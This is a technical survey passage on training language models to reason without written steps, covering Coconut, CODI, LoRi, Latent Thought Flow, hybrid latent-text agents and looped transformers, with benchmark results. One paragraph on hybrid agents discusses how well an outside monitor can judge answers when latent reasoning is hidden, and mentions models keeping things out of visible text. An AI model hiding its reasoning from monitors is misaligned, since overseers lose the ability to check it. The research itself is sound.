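Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that used another method to teach GPT-2 Small multiplication without written steps, training it on a mix of shorter and longer problems with up to 14 digits. That method relies on special properties of arithmetic, whereas stepwise internalization can in principle use any worked solution.

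### Results on word problems

To test the method on GSM8K, the researchers trained on about 378,000 word problems, most of them written by GPT-4. The scores are again in percent:

| Model | Explicit CoT | No-CoT | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

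Every model did better than its no-CoT baseline but clearly worse than with explicit CoT. The two GPT-2 models also did better than with hidden-state distillation, which gave 20% for the small one and 22% for the medium one. Phi-3 gained only three points over its baseline, although it was the most accurate of the four with explicit CoT, and Deng and colleagues do not explain why.

A plausible explanation for the difference from multiplication is that each word problem needs its own plan, while multiplication follows the same procedure every time. In a word problem, the model has to decide which quantities to combine before it can calculate anything. The length of the working cannot explain the difference, because a typical GSM8K solution in these experiments has about 24 tokens, a tenth as many as a nine-digit multiplication.

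### Other deletion schedules

Deng and colleagues suggested that future versions could adjust how fast they delete steps based on the loss. Experiments in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) give a reason to do so. They tested Coconut, which replaces written steps with latent thoughts, on a graph path-finding task. Coconut moved to the next stage every 25 epochs, whether or not it had mastered the last one. Its accuracy reached 68.1% at stage 7, fell to 49.1% at stage 11 and later recovered. The paper attributes this instability to the fixed schedule. It also describes an alternative in which the model advances only after scoring above 90% on five checks in a row.

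Other researchers have changed how much text they remove at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses a much slower schedule on algorithmic tasks. It removes 16 tokens at a time until 128 remain, then 8 at a time, with 16 epochs of training at each stage. *TwT* (2025) has just three stages. The student learns from full reasoning, then from a shortened version that the teacher adapts to the student's output, and finally from answers alone.

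Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, match the schedule to the structure of the written steps. Their task is to multiply k hidden inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. The steps multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. The schedule removes one level of the tree at a time, starting with the lowest, which contains about half the steps. This takes log₂ k stages instead of k − 1, or 6 instead of 63 for 64 inputs. They also prove that the schedule works for a simplified transformer.

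Gradual deletion may not always be necessary. In some experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues trained on a fixed mixture of long and short chains, which may be enough for the model to learn the task. When they did delete tokens gradually, accuracy on inputs unlike the training data fell as they removed more of the chain.

Some newer systems replace the written steps instead of just deleting them. For example, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains safety classifiers in stages, replacing the written rationale with a fixed number of latent positions.

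### Matching the overall shape of the reasoning

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) return to hidden-state distillation in *LoRi*, short for low-rank distillation for implicit reasoning. They noticed that a teacher's hidden states vary mostly along relatively few directions while it writes out a solution. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, but a much smaller set of directions captures most of the variation. LoRi finds these directions and trains the student to match the teacher along them.

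The student works through five latent thoughts instead of writing out its steps, so its states cannot match the teacher's tokens one by one. LoRi compares summary statistics instead. It first projects both sets of hidden states onto the chosen directions. This gives a matrix G with M rows, one for each teacher token or student thought. It then computes the mean of the rows, μ, and a matrix C = GᵀG / M, which records how the coordinates vary together. The loss penalizes differences between the student (S) and the teacher (T):

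L_rationale = ω_C‖C_S − C_T‖² + ω_μ‖μ_S − μ_T‖²

The weights ω_C and ω_μ set how much each difference counts toward the loss. This comparison works for a solution of any length, but neither statistic depends on the order of the rows. Reversing the order of the teacher's states would not change the loss, so this part of the training cannot teach the student the order of the steps.

Another part of the loss, the anchor term, compares the two models' hidden states at a fixed phrase just before the answer, such as "The final answer is". Adding this term raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's GSM8K score from 39.8% to 50.0% but lowered LLaMA-3.2-3B's from 71.3% to 70.0%. The student also trains on ordinary text, so it can still write out its steps on request.

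The table gives results on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, a version with larger numbers, in percent correct:

| Model | GSM8K: no-CoT | LoRi | Explicit CoT | GSM8K-Hard: no-CoT | LoRi | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 30.9 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41.7 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 10.5 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
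| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 9.8 | 26.1 | 34.3 |

With LoRi, the largest model did better on GSM8K without writing out its steps than a separately trained model that wrote them out. When the LoRi model also wrote out its steps, it scored 80.4%, about a point higher than when it skipped them. On GSM8K-Hard, it scored 27.2% even with written steps, compared with 34.3% for the separately trained model, so most of the loss on that benchmark seems to come from the LoRi training itself.

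Solgi and colleagues also list a score of 19.0% on GSM8K for LLaMA-3.2-1B with a method labeled "iCoT", which is apparently stepwise internalization. This is below the no-CoT score of 30.9%, which suggests that simply deleting the steps does not transfer easily to newer models.

LoRi answers five to seven times faster than explicit CoT. It also takes less compute to train than CODI, a 2025 method that matches hidden states only just before the answer. For the 1-billion-weight model, fine-tuning LoRi's teacher took 4.75 GPU-hours and distillation added about a minute, while CODI took 16.5 GPU-hours. CODI scored slightly higher than LoRi on GSM8K at that size (55.6%), but reached only 61.1% at 8 billion weights. *TAC-CoT* (2026) also matches states just before the answer and combines this with tool calls, which the model still writes as text.

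All of LoRi's main results are on mathematics. In the same paper, training LLaMA-3.2-1B to write out its steps made it less accurate on coding, science and commonsense questions than training it on answers alone. Because LoRi distills written reasoning, it is of little use on tasks where that reasoning doesn't help.

### Learning from a teacher that has read the steps

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, apply internalization to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. They use two copies of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. The student copy sees only the question x. The teacher copy also sees the first part of a trace z that led to a correct answer. The student writes a response r, and at each token i the loss compares the two copies' predictions:

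loss = Σ_i KL( P_student(· | x, r_{<i}) ‖ P_teacher(· | x, z_{≤αm}, r_{<i}) )

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this direction, it is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher considers improbable under its own distribution. α is the fraction of the m-token trace given to the teacher but not to the student. At α = 1, the teacher receives the whole trace, so the student learns to produce a solution directly. Each value of α has its own training run, and the trace is not deleted gradually.

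On GSM8K, the 4-billion-weight model scored 94% with a full trace of about 2,300 tokens and 86% without one. After training at α = 1, it scored about 92% with nearly 300 tokens per problem, an eighth as many as the full trace. This was about as many as it wrote without a trace before training, so it was still writing out a solution rather than answering at once. Some of the shortening had nothing to do with the hidden trace, since the student's responses were about as short at α = 0, where the teacher is given none of the trace, as at α = 0.7.

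The second task was graph coloring, in which the model must give each point in a network a different color from its neighbors. The untrained student got 29% of these problems right and the teacher 92%. Students trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 beat the teacher by four or five percentage points while writing roughly half to two-thirds as much. At α = 1, accuracy fell to 12% and responses were about 70 tokens long.

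Kalwar and colleagues conclude from this that a model cannot fully internalize the reasoning for graph coloring. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning complicates that conclusion. When they trained the same model on only the questions and solutions, it solved 88.7% of the problems in about 68 tokens. But it had learned something much narrower. It scored 11.4% on graphs that need six colors, where the teacher scored 45%, and got nothing right on GSM8K.

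## How can a model reason in vectors instead of words?

In continuous latent reasoning, a model feeds its last hidden state back in as input several times before it writes its answer. Researchers call each of these vectors a latent thought. Unlike stepwise internalization, this method gives the model extra forward passes without extra words. Small models trained this way can nearly match explicit CoT on grade-school word problems. The training is slow and awkward, though, and systems from 2026 change it considerably.

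### Feeding the hidden state back

When a model writes text, its next input is the embedding of the token it has just chosen, the vector that represents that token at the bottom of the network. In latent mode, the model skips the token and computes the next input directly from its last hidden state, h_t:

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here e_{t+1} is the input at the next position, and g is a simple map that may leave the vector unchanged. After K of these steps, the model goes back to text. In a network with L layers, information can then pass through about K × L more layers before the answer. Written tokens extend the computation in the same way but carry much less information. (Looped models also reuse their layers, but without adding a position to the sequence.)

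Latent mode also helps in training because g is smooth, so the gradient can be used to calculate how a small change to an early thought would have affected the answer. Choosing a token is a discrete step that blocks the gradient.

### Coconut's training in stages

Coconut uses the identity for g, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. That state has already passed through the network's final normalization, which keeps its numbers from growing too large. Hao and colleagues put one marker after the question to start latent mode and another to end it. They normally fix the number of thoughts in advance, although using a small classifier to determine when to stop worked about as well.

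The training adapts stepwise internalization, but it removes whole steps and puts latent thoughts in their place. At stage k, k × c latent thoughts replace the first k written steps. The loss is

L_k = −log P(s_{k+1}, …, s_M, y | x, h_1, …, h_{kc})

where x is the question, s_1 to s_M are the written steps, y is the answer and h_1 to h_{kc} are the latent thoughts. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step (c = 2). In one problem, John's grass grows half an inch a month, and he pays $100 to have it cut from 4 inches to 2 whenever it reaches 4. How much does he pay in a year?

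| Stage | Latent thoughts | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| Final | 6 | none | 300 |

A few solutions are much longer than three steps, so the final stage deletes any remaining reasoning text without adding more thoughts. The first two thoughts can be any vectors that help the model predict the remaining text. The loss doesn't require them to represent "4 − 2 = 2", and Hao and colleagues hope this freedom leads to better representations than words.

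They tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two logic benchmarks built from invented concepts. ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from a chain of facts. ProsQA asks which of two categories something belongs to, and its facts contain many branches that lead nowhere. The scores are in percent correct:

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No-CoT | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
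| Stepwise internalization | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Latent thoughts, no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, adding latent thoughts to staged training raised accuracy by 12.5 points, while adding pause tokens, which carry no content from one pass to the next, raised it by only 2.5. Coconut was still nine points behind explicit CoT, though it took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. On ProsQA, nearly all the improvement came from the staged training, since a model with no latent thoughts reached 95.5%. Without staged training, latent thoughts were no better than direct answers on any of the three benchmarks.

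Accuracy on GSM8K rose as the number of thoughts per step increased from zero to two. With three, it fell slightly and varied more between runs, because the loss jumped when training moved to the last stage. Larger models gained less. With one thought per step, Llama 3.2-3B scored 31.7%, compared with 26.0% for its no-CoT baseline, and Llama 3-8B scored 43.6%, compared with 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suggest that long training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors.

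### Holding several next steps at once

The boldest claim about Coconut is that one latent thought can hold several possible next steps, so that the model searches many paths at once. One ProsQA question shows what this would mean. It lists 23 facts and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. These are the facts that can be reached from Tom:

- Tom is a terpus and a dumpus.
- Every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus.
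- Every gerpus is a brimpus and a lorpus.
- Every fompus is a yerpus.
- Every brimpus is a lempus.

A model that reasons in words has to pick one branch at a time. If it writes "Tom is a dumpus", it is at a dead end, and if it goes from terpus to fompus, it gets stuck at yerpus. Breadth-first search avoids the choice by following every branch one level at a time. It reaches terpus and dumpus at the first step, then fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, then yerpus and lempus, but it never reaches scrompus.

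A vector can store this whole set. Suppose each concept has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After one step, the latent thought could be

(Tom + terpus + dumpus) / √3

After three steps, the thought would contain nine concepts, each with a weight of 1/√9, or 1/3. To answer the question, the model takes the dot product of the thought with each candidate, which gives 1/3 for lempus and 0 for scrompus.

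Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can search this way. One layer gathers the two ends of each fact into a single position. The other finds every fact whose starting point is already in the latent thought and adds its end point. The search needs at most D latent thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. With written steps and a fixed number of layers, the best known method needs on the order of n² steps for a graph of n points. No one has proved that this many steps are necessary, so the true gap may be smaller.

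They also trained a two-layer model with latent thoughts, and it beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. The two-layer model's attention patterns and vectors resembled those in the proof, even though the training examples showed only one best path through each graph. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyzes how training produces these mixed states.

The evidence from Coconut itself is less direct. Hao and colleagues interrupted GPT-2 after one or two latent thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each concept it might write first. In a question about Alex, who belongs to four categories, the most probable concept was lempus (0.33) after one thought and rorpus (0.87) after two. Rorpus is reached through grimpus, not lempus, so a search that always followed the most probable concept would have missed it. Across the test set, the probabilities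 of the leading candidates were close together after the first thought and further apart after the second.

Hao and colleagues argue that waiting helps because a concept near the end of its branch is easier to judge, and the model's probabilities were more accurate for such concepts. In the Alex example, the explicit-CoT model got stuck and invented a fact. Coconut failed when it had to start writing after one thought but succeeded after two.

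These results are consistent with a parallel search but don't establish one. Any language model spreads probability over several words when its prediction is uncertain, so the 0.33 shows only that GPT-2's probability wasn't yet concentrated on one branch. The high ProsQA score isn't good evidence, because models without latent thoughts did about as well. With 12 layers and paths of about four steps, GPT-2 can probably do much of the search within ordinary forward passes. The two-layer model is stronger evidence because it has too few layers to do this and the researchers examined its vectors directly.

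### CODI: one model as teacher and student

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that Coconut does worse than explicit CoT on GSM8K because it is trained in stages. If the model forgets something or fails to learn a good thought at one stage, the problem carries over into the next. CODI removes the stages and trains a single model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the steps and the answer. As the student, it learns to produce six latent thoughts after the question and then the answer. CODI uses a small two-layer network as g.

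The total loss is

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD

L_teacher is the ordinary loss on the written steps and answer, and L_student is the loss on the student's answer alone. L_KD connects the two tasks by comparing their hidden states at one position, the colon in "The answer is:":

L_KD = (1/M)·Σ_l |h_l(teacher) − h_l(student)|

The sum covers all M layers. Training treats the teacher's states as fixed targets, so this term changes only the student's side. It also rescales each layer, since the numbers are much larger in some layers than in others.

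The colon is useful because the model is about to give the answer and can attend to everything before it. Shen and colleagues show, in a calculation that leaves out part of the attention formula, that written steps add a shift to the hidden state there. The student has to produce the same shift using its six thoughts.

The teacher's text leaves out the last step. In the grass problem, it would end at "12 / 4 = 3", so the teacher would still have to compute 100 × 3 at the colon. If the text included "100 × 3 = 300", the teacher could copy 300, and its hidden state would contain little information about the reasoning. Including the last step lowered GPT-2's score from 43.7% to 31.7%.

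Removing L_KD lowered accuracy to 24.5%, even though the model could still write out its steps well. With a separate teacher that was trained beforehand and then frozen, accuracy was 27.1%, but it rose to 42.2% when the student also practiced writing the steps. Replacing g with the identity lowered accuracy by only about one point.

These are the GSM8K results, in percent correct, for training solutions written either as bare equations or in full sentences:

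| Model and training text | No-CoT | CODI | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, equations | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, sentences | 30.9 | 49.7 | 54.1 |

GPT-2 essentially matched the accuracy of explicit CoT, and answered 2.7 times as fast as CoT written in equations and 5.9 times as fast as CoT written in sentences. The larger model scored four to six points below explicit CoT. Six thoughts worked best. Shen and colleagues think that fewer could not hold all the steps of a typical problem, while more made training harder without adding anything useful.

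### Why latent thoughts are hard to train

Ordinary training on worked solutions is fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the network can process every position in parallel and check each prediction against the next word. It can't do this with latent thoughts, because each one is the input for the next. Coconut needs n + 1 forward passes to train on an example with n thoughts. Storing earlier results saves repeated work, but the passes still have to run one after another.

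There is also no correct vector to compare a thought with. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes Coconut's stages as a way around this problem, because the text that follows a latent thought provides the training signal that the thought itself lacks. In the last stage, only the answer provides this signal. CODI has a similar weakness because its first thought is at least six steps away from the answer. Shen and colleagues expect longer chains to be harder to train for this reason.

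Reinforcement learning could in principle train a model from correct answers alone. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Common methods such as PPO and GRPO do this with a ratio for each token:

ρ_t = P_new(token t) / P_old(token t)

P_old is the token's probability when the model made the attempt, and P_new is its probability under the updated weights. A Coconut or CODI thought has no such probability, because the model calculates it instead of sampling it. The same question also leads to the same thoughts every time, so there are no alternative lines of reasoning to compare. In 2026, Latent Thought Flow addressed this by making the thoughts random, while Hybrid Reasoning Agents kept them fixed and applied reinforcement learning to the text around them.

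### Latent Thought Flow

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, have the model draw each thought from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

z_{t+1} ~ N(μ(s_t), σ²(s_t))

Here s_t is the question together with the thoughts so far, and the network computes the mean μ and the spread σ² from it. Before each new thought, the model stops with probability π(s_t) and gives its answer, so the number of thoughts can vary between questions.

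The reward for a complete path of thoughts τ is

R(τ) = V(τ)·exp(−λT)

where V measures the quality of the answer, T is the number of thoughts and λ sets the cost of each one. V combines a score for being correct with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so even a failed attempt provides some information. Most reinforcement learning looks for the path with the highest reward. Latent Thought Flow instead learns to sample every path in proportion to its reward. If λ were 0.1, for example, a path of two thoughts would be e^{0.3}, or about 1.35, times as likely as an equally good path of five. Several different ways of reaching the answer can survive in training.

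To learn these proportions, Zou and colleagues use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. One can picture reward as water flowing through a branching set of pipes. The flow F(s_t) into a point must equal the flow out, some of which leaves when the model stops. The part that leaves is F(s_t)·π(s_t), and it has to equal the reward for stopping there. This gives

F(s_t) = R(stop at s_t) / π(s_t)

The rest of the flow continues to the next thought, so

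F(s_t)·(1 − π(s_t))·q(z_{t+1} | s_t) = F(s_{t+1})

where q is the density of the Gaussian distribution at the thought the model drew. Training penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, over every stretch of the path. Calculating the flows requires an answer and a reward after each thought, and these give the early thoughts feedback that does not depend on the final answer alone.

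Two other parts of the method stabilize training. One ties early latent thoughts to written rationales to keep the model from producing meaningless vectors. The other gives more weight to stretches where the distribution is wide, which raised accuracy by about one point.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on two easier sets of questions. These are the GSM8K results in percent, where ReGuLaR is the strongest earlier latent method in the comparison:

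| Base model | Explicit CoT | Coconut | ReGuLaR | Latent Thought Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 15.7 | 20.5 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 15.9 | 24.9 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 17.1 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 19.2 | 36.1 | 50.1 | 53.1 |

Latent Thought Flow used about 3.3 thoughts per GSM8K problem and barely more than one on the easier sets. The explicit-CoT scores in this comparison are suspiciously low. Shen and colleagues got 61.6% from a LLaMA-3.2 1B model fine-tuned to write its steps. They also got 55.6% with CODI, which scores 13.3% here. All the methods in this comparison had the same limited training budget, which may have hurt some more than others. The results support an advantage for Latent Thought Flow over other latent methods under these conditions, but not over explicit CoT in general.

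The comparison of training objectives is more informative because only the objective changes. On the 1-billion-weight model, GRPO averaged 47.5% accuracy across the three datasets with 12.3 thoughts per question, while Latent Thought Flow averaged 59.7% with 1.9 thoughts. Two older GFlowNet objectives, which also sample in proportion to reward, reached 56.0% and 56.8% with more than seven thoughts. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from sampling this way, and the new objective mainly reduced the number of thoughts.

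Such short paths help little on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method used a single latent thought and solved 8% to 17% of the problems, depending on the base model. ReGuLaR did slightly worse, and Coconut, with six latent thoughts, solved 5% to 9%.

### Switching between vectors and text

A model that works as an agent has to write, because search engines and code interpreters accept only text. A different team, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, built models that alternate between latent thoughts and text as they work. Their map from hidden state to input is called HybridLink:

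g(h) = h + W₂·σ(W₁·h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first term keeps the hidden state, and the second makes it more like the token embeddings that the network normally takes as input. This adjustment matters much more here than it did in CODI. A 14-billion-weight model scored 88.2% with the full map and 71.4% with the identity map on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

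The model enters latent mode by writing a special marker, which it chooses like any other token. It leaves when its latest thought is closer to the closing marker's embedding than to any other token's. It can enter latent mode many times in one task and stay as long as it needs each time. Since the latent thoughts can't be rebuilt from a text transcript, the system keeps the network's stored attention data from one tool call to the next.

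For training, Zou and colleagues converted existing written solutions into 54,000 that mix text with latent steps. They used other language models and the trained model's uncertainty to decide which steps should become latent. Steps the model could easily predict became latent, while uncertain steps, tool calls and key decisions stayed in text. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for Coconut, which is that vectors help most when the next step is unclear.

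The method also gives each latent thought a target, the embedding of the word it replaces. But the model has to work from its own imperfect thoughts when it is used, so training on correct embeddings alone is not enough. Unlike a wrongly chosen word, which is still a familiar input, a slightly wrong vector resembles nothing in training, and the errors grow over tens or hundreds of steps. Zou and colleagues therefore process each example twice. The first pass reads the correct text and predicts the latent thoughts, and the second reads those predictions in place of the words. This takes two passes however many thoughts there are, and it raised the 14-billion-weight model's MATH500 score from 73.8% to 84.2%.

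Reinforcement learning comes next. Given the preceding context and fixed weights, the model can produce only one latent thought, so that thought has a probability of 1. The probability of a whole attempt is then just the product over the tokens the model sampled:

P(attempt | x) = ∏ P(y_t | everything before t)

The product covers only text positions, where the ratio ρ_t has its usual meaning. But once training changes the weights, the model would produce different latent thoughts, and the old text would no longer follow from them. The system therefore records the latent thoughts from each attempt and replays them unchanged when it updates the weights. This makes the calculation workable, but the reward improves the thoughts only indirectly, through weights they share with the text.

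The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-weight model, in percent. GRPO and its variant for agents, ARPO, train models that reason entirely in text.

| Benchmark | Coconut | GRPO | ARPO | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 51.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 9.6 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
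| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 26.8 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 3.9 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.7 |
| WebWalker (finding facts on websites) | 0.5 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 42.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 14.4 |

The gains in mathematics are about two points, within the average margin of error of 3.8 points. On the last three benchmarks, the gains range from 5 to 10 points with a margin of about 1.7, so the advantage there looks real. A latent step takes about as much computation as a written token, so the model can only save computation by taking fewer steps. The 8-billion-weight model took about 1,100 steps per problem, compared with 2,300 for a text-only agent. Across the three sizes, the hybrid agents ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the text-only agents.

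The latent thoughts affect the result, but they seem to carry little information that a word could not. When Zou and colleagues replaced every thought with the embedding of its nearest token, the 14-billion-weight model's score on MATH500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%. With random tokens, it fell to 44.6%. When they blocked latent mode so that the model had to reason in text, it scored 78.8%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on switching between modes. The small loss from using the nearest token is unsurprising, because training pushed each thought toward the embedding of a particular word. But it makes a hidden search over many paths an unlikely explanation for the model's success.

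Because the latent thoughts stay close to words, a developer can also translate them into rough text. Zou and colleagues also tested how well an outside model could predict whether the agent's answer to a math problem was correct when the latent parts were hidden. They measured this by ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.840 on the 8-billion-weight hybrid agent and 0.772 on a text-only agent of the same size. With 14-billion-weight agents, a stronger monitor scored about 0.99 on both types. The training data favored this result, because another language model had checked that the visible text was enough to follow each decision. Spotting an honest mistake in mathematics is also easier than catching a model that has a reason to keep something out of its text.

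## Can repeated layers or extra positions replace written steps?

Repeated layers and extra positions both give a model more hidden computation before it answers, without feeding its thoughts back in as input. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times within one forward pass. Other models process extra meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots. Looping can make a small model reason about as well as one with more layers, but most of the benefit comes from the first two to four passes. The strongest looped models still write out their reasoning. Meaningless tokens help with fewer problems than looping does, because they let a model do more calculations in parallel but no more in sequence.

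### Depth without extra weights

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, write k ⊗ L for a stack of k layers that runs L times. If f stands for the whole stack, a model with three loops computes

f(f(f(x)))

A model with k layers run L times has a depth of k × L layers but stores the weights of only k. For example, a 12-layer model run twice is as deep as a 24-layer model and needs about as much computation, but stores half as many layers.

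The researchers first trained small models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without showing them any intermediate sums. On 32 numbers, a single layer got nothing right. The same layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model scored 100%. On word problems written as symbols, one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2%, while one layer run once scored 24.5%. Accuracy on these tasks seems to depend much more on how many layers the model runs through than on how many weights it has.

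They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The 24-layer model had about a billion weights. Apart from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, the scores are in percent:

| Measure | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 24 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
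| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Math word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Synthetic reasoning tasks | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

Looping closed only about a third of the gap in perplexity and in remembered facts, but on word problems and synthetic reasoning the looped model beat the model with twice as many layers. When Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of four layers, its score on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and its perplexity barely changed. Similarity between layers therefore seems to help reasoning even when it doesn't reduce the number of weights.

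Accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy = α·log(D) + β

where D is the depth and α and β depend on the task. Under this formula, going from 4 to 8 layers of depth adds as many points as going from 24 to 48, so each further point costs more computation than the last.

### Loops as hidden steps

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that loops can replace a chain of thought. For any transformer that writes m tokens of reasoning, a looped transformer with slightly more layers can reach the same result in m loops if m blank tokens follow the question. The first loop computes the first reasoning token and stores it at the first blank position. The second loop reads that position and fills the next one, and so on. A counter keeps every position fixed except the one being filled. For 12 × 34, the loops would fill the blank positions with "48 + 360 = 408", one token per loop, without writing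 any of it as text.

This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The construction also hides the chain without shortening it, since the m loops still run one after another. Loops can sometimes do better because each one updates every position at once. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, for problems such as modular addition, a single layer can combine n items in log₂ n loops, rounded up. That many loops is enough to merge the items in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until one remains. Thirty-two numbers would take 5 loops, compared with 31 additions for a written running total.

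### A model with 132 layers of depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, four that repeat and two at the end. With r loops, its depth is 2 + 4r + 2, or 132 layers for 32 loops. Each loop computes

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

where R is the block of four layers, s_i is the hidden state after loop i, and e is the text as encoded by the first two layers. The initial state s_0 is random noise. Because e enters every loop, the result depends on the text and not just on where the process started. The researchers varied the number of loops during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with more or fewer.

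The first two training runs failed. In the first, the model produced nearly the same hidden state for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Different normalization and a lower learning rate fixed this in the third run.

On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model's accuracy without written steps rose from 23.0% with 4 loops to 32.5% with 8 and 38.2% with 32. Guessing gives 25%. The useful number of loops depended on how much text the model had to process. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops, but with 25 to 50 examples it kept improving up to about 32 loops.

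The best-known result, 42% on GSM8K, is weaker evidence for hidden reasoning because the looped model wrote out its steps in that test. With one loop, it scored zero. Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same layers but no repetition. After 180 billion tokens, that model scored 2.2% and the looped model scored 10.2%. The two had the same number of weights and training data, but the looped model used more computation. Training it took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, yet it performed roughly like OLMo-7B, an older open model with 7 billion weights.

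### Ouro

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion weights and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion weights and 48 layers. Both run all their layers up to four times. The researchers started with eight loops but cut this to four after training became unstable.

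Ouro learns when to stop. After each loop t, a small gate estimates the probability p_t that this is the right place to answer. The training loss for each token is

L = Σ_t p_t·ℓ_t − β·H(p)

where ℓ_t is the penalty for a poor prediction after loop t, and H(p) is largest when the probability is spread evenly over the loops. Without the second term, training tends to push all the probability onto the last loop. In use, the model stops once the total probability of having stopped passes a chosen threshold. With further training of the gate, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with an average of 2.5 loops. All four loops gave 67%. Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, found that the released code does not yet save this computation, because it runs every loop and then chooses which result to use.

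The larger Ouro model scored 90.9% on MATH500, compared with 62.3% for Qwen3-8B, which has three times as many weights. On MMLU, Ouro scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B, at 74.6% to 76.6%. The two models were trained on different data, and the last stage of Ouro's training included worked solutions, so looping may account for only part of the difference.

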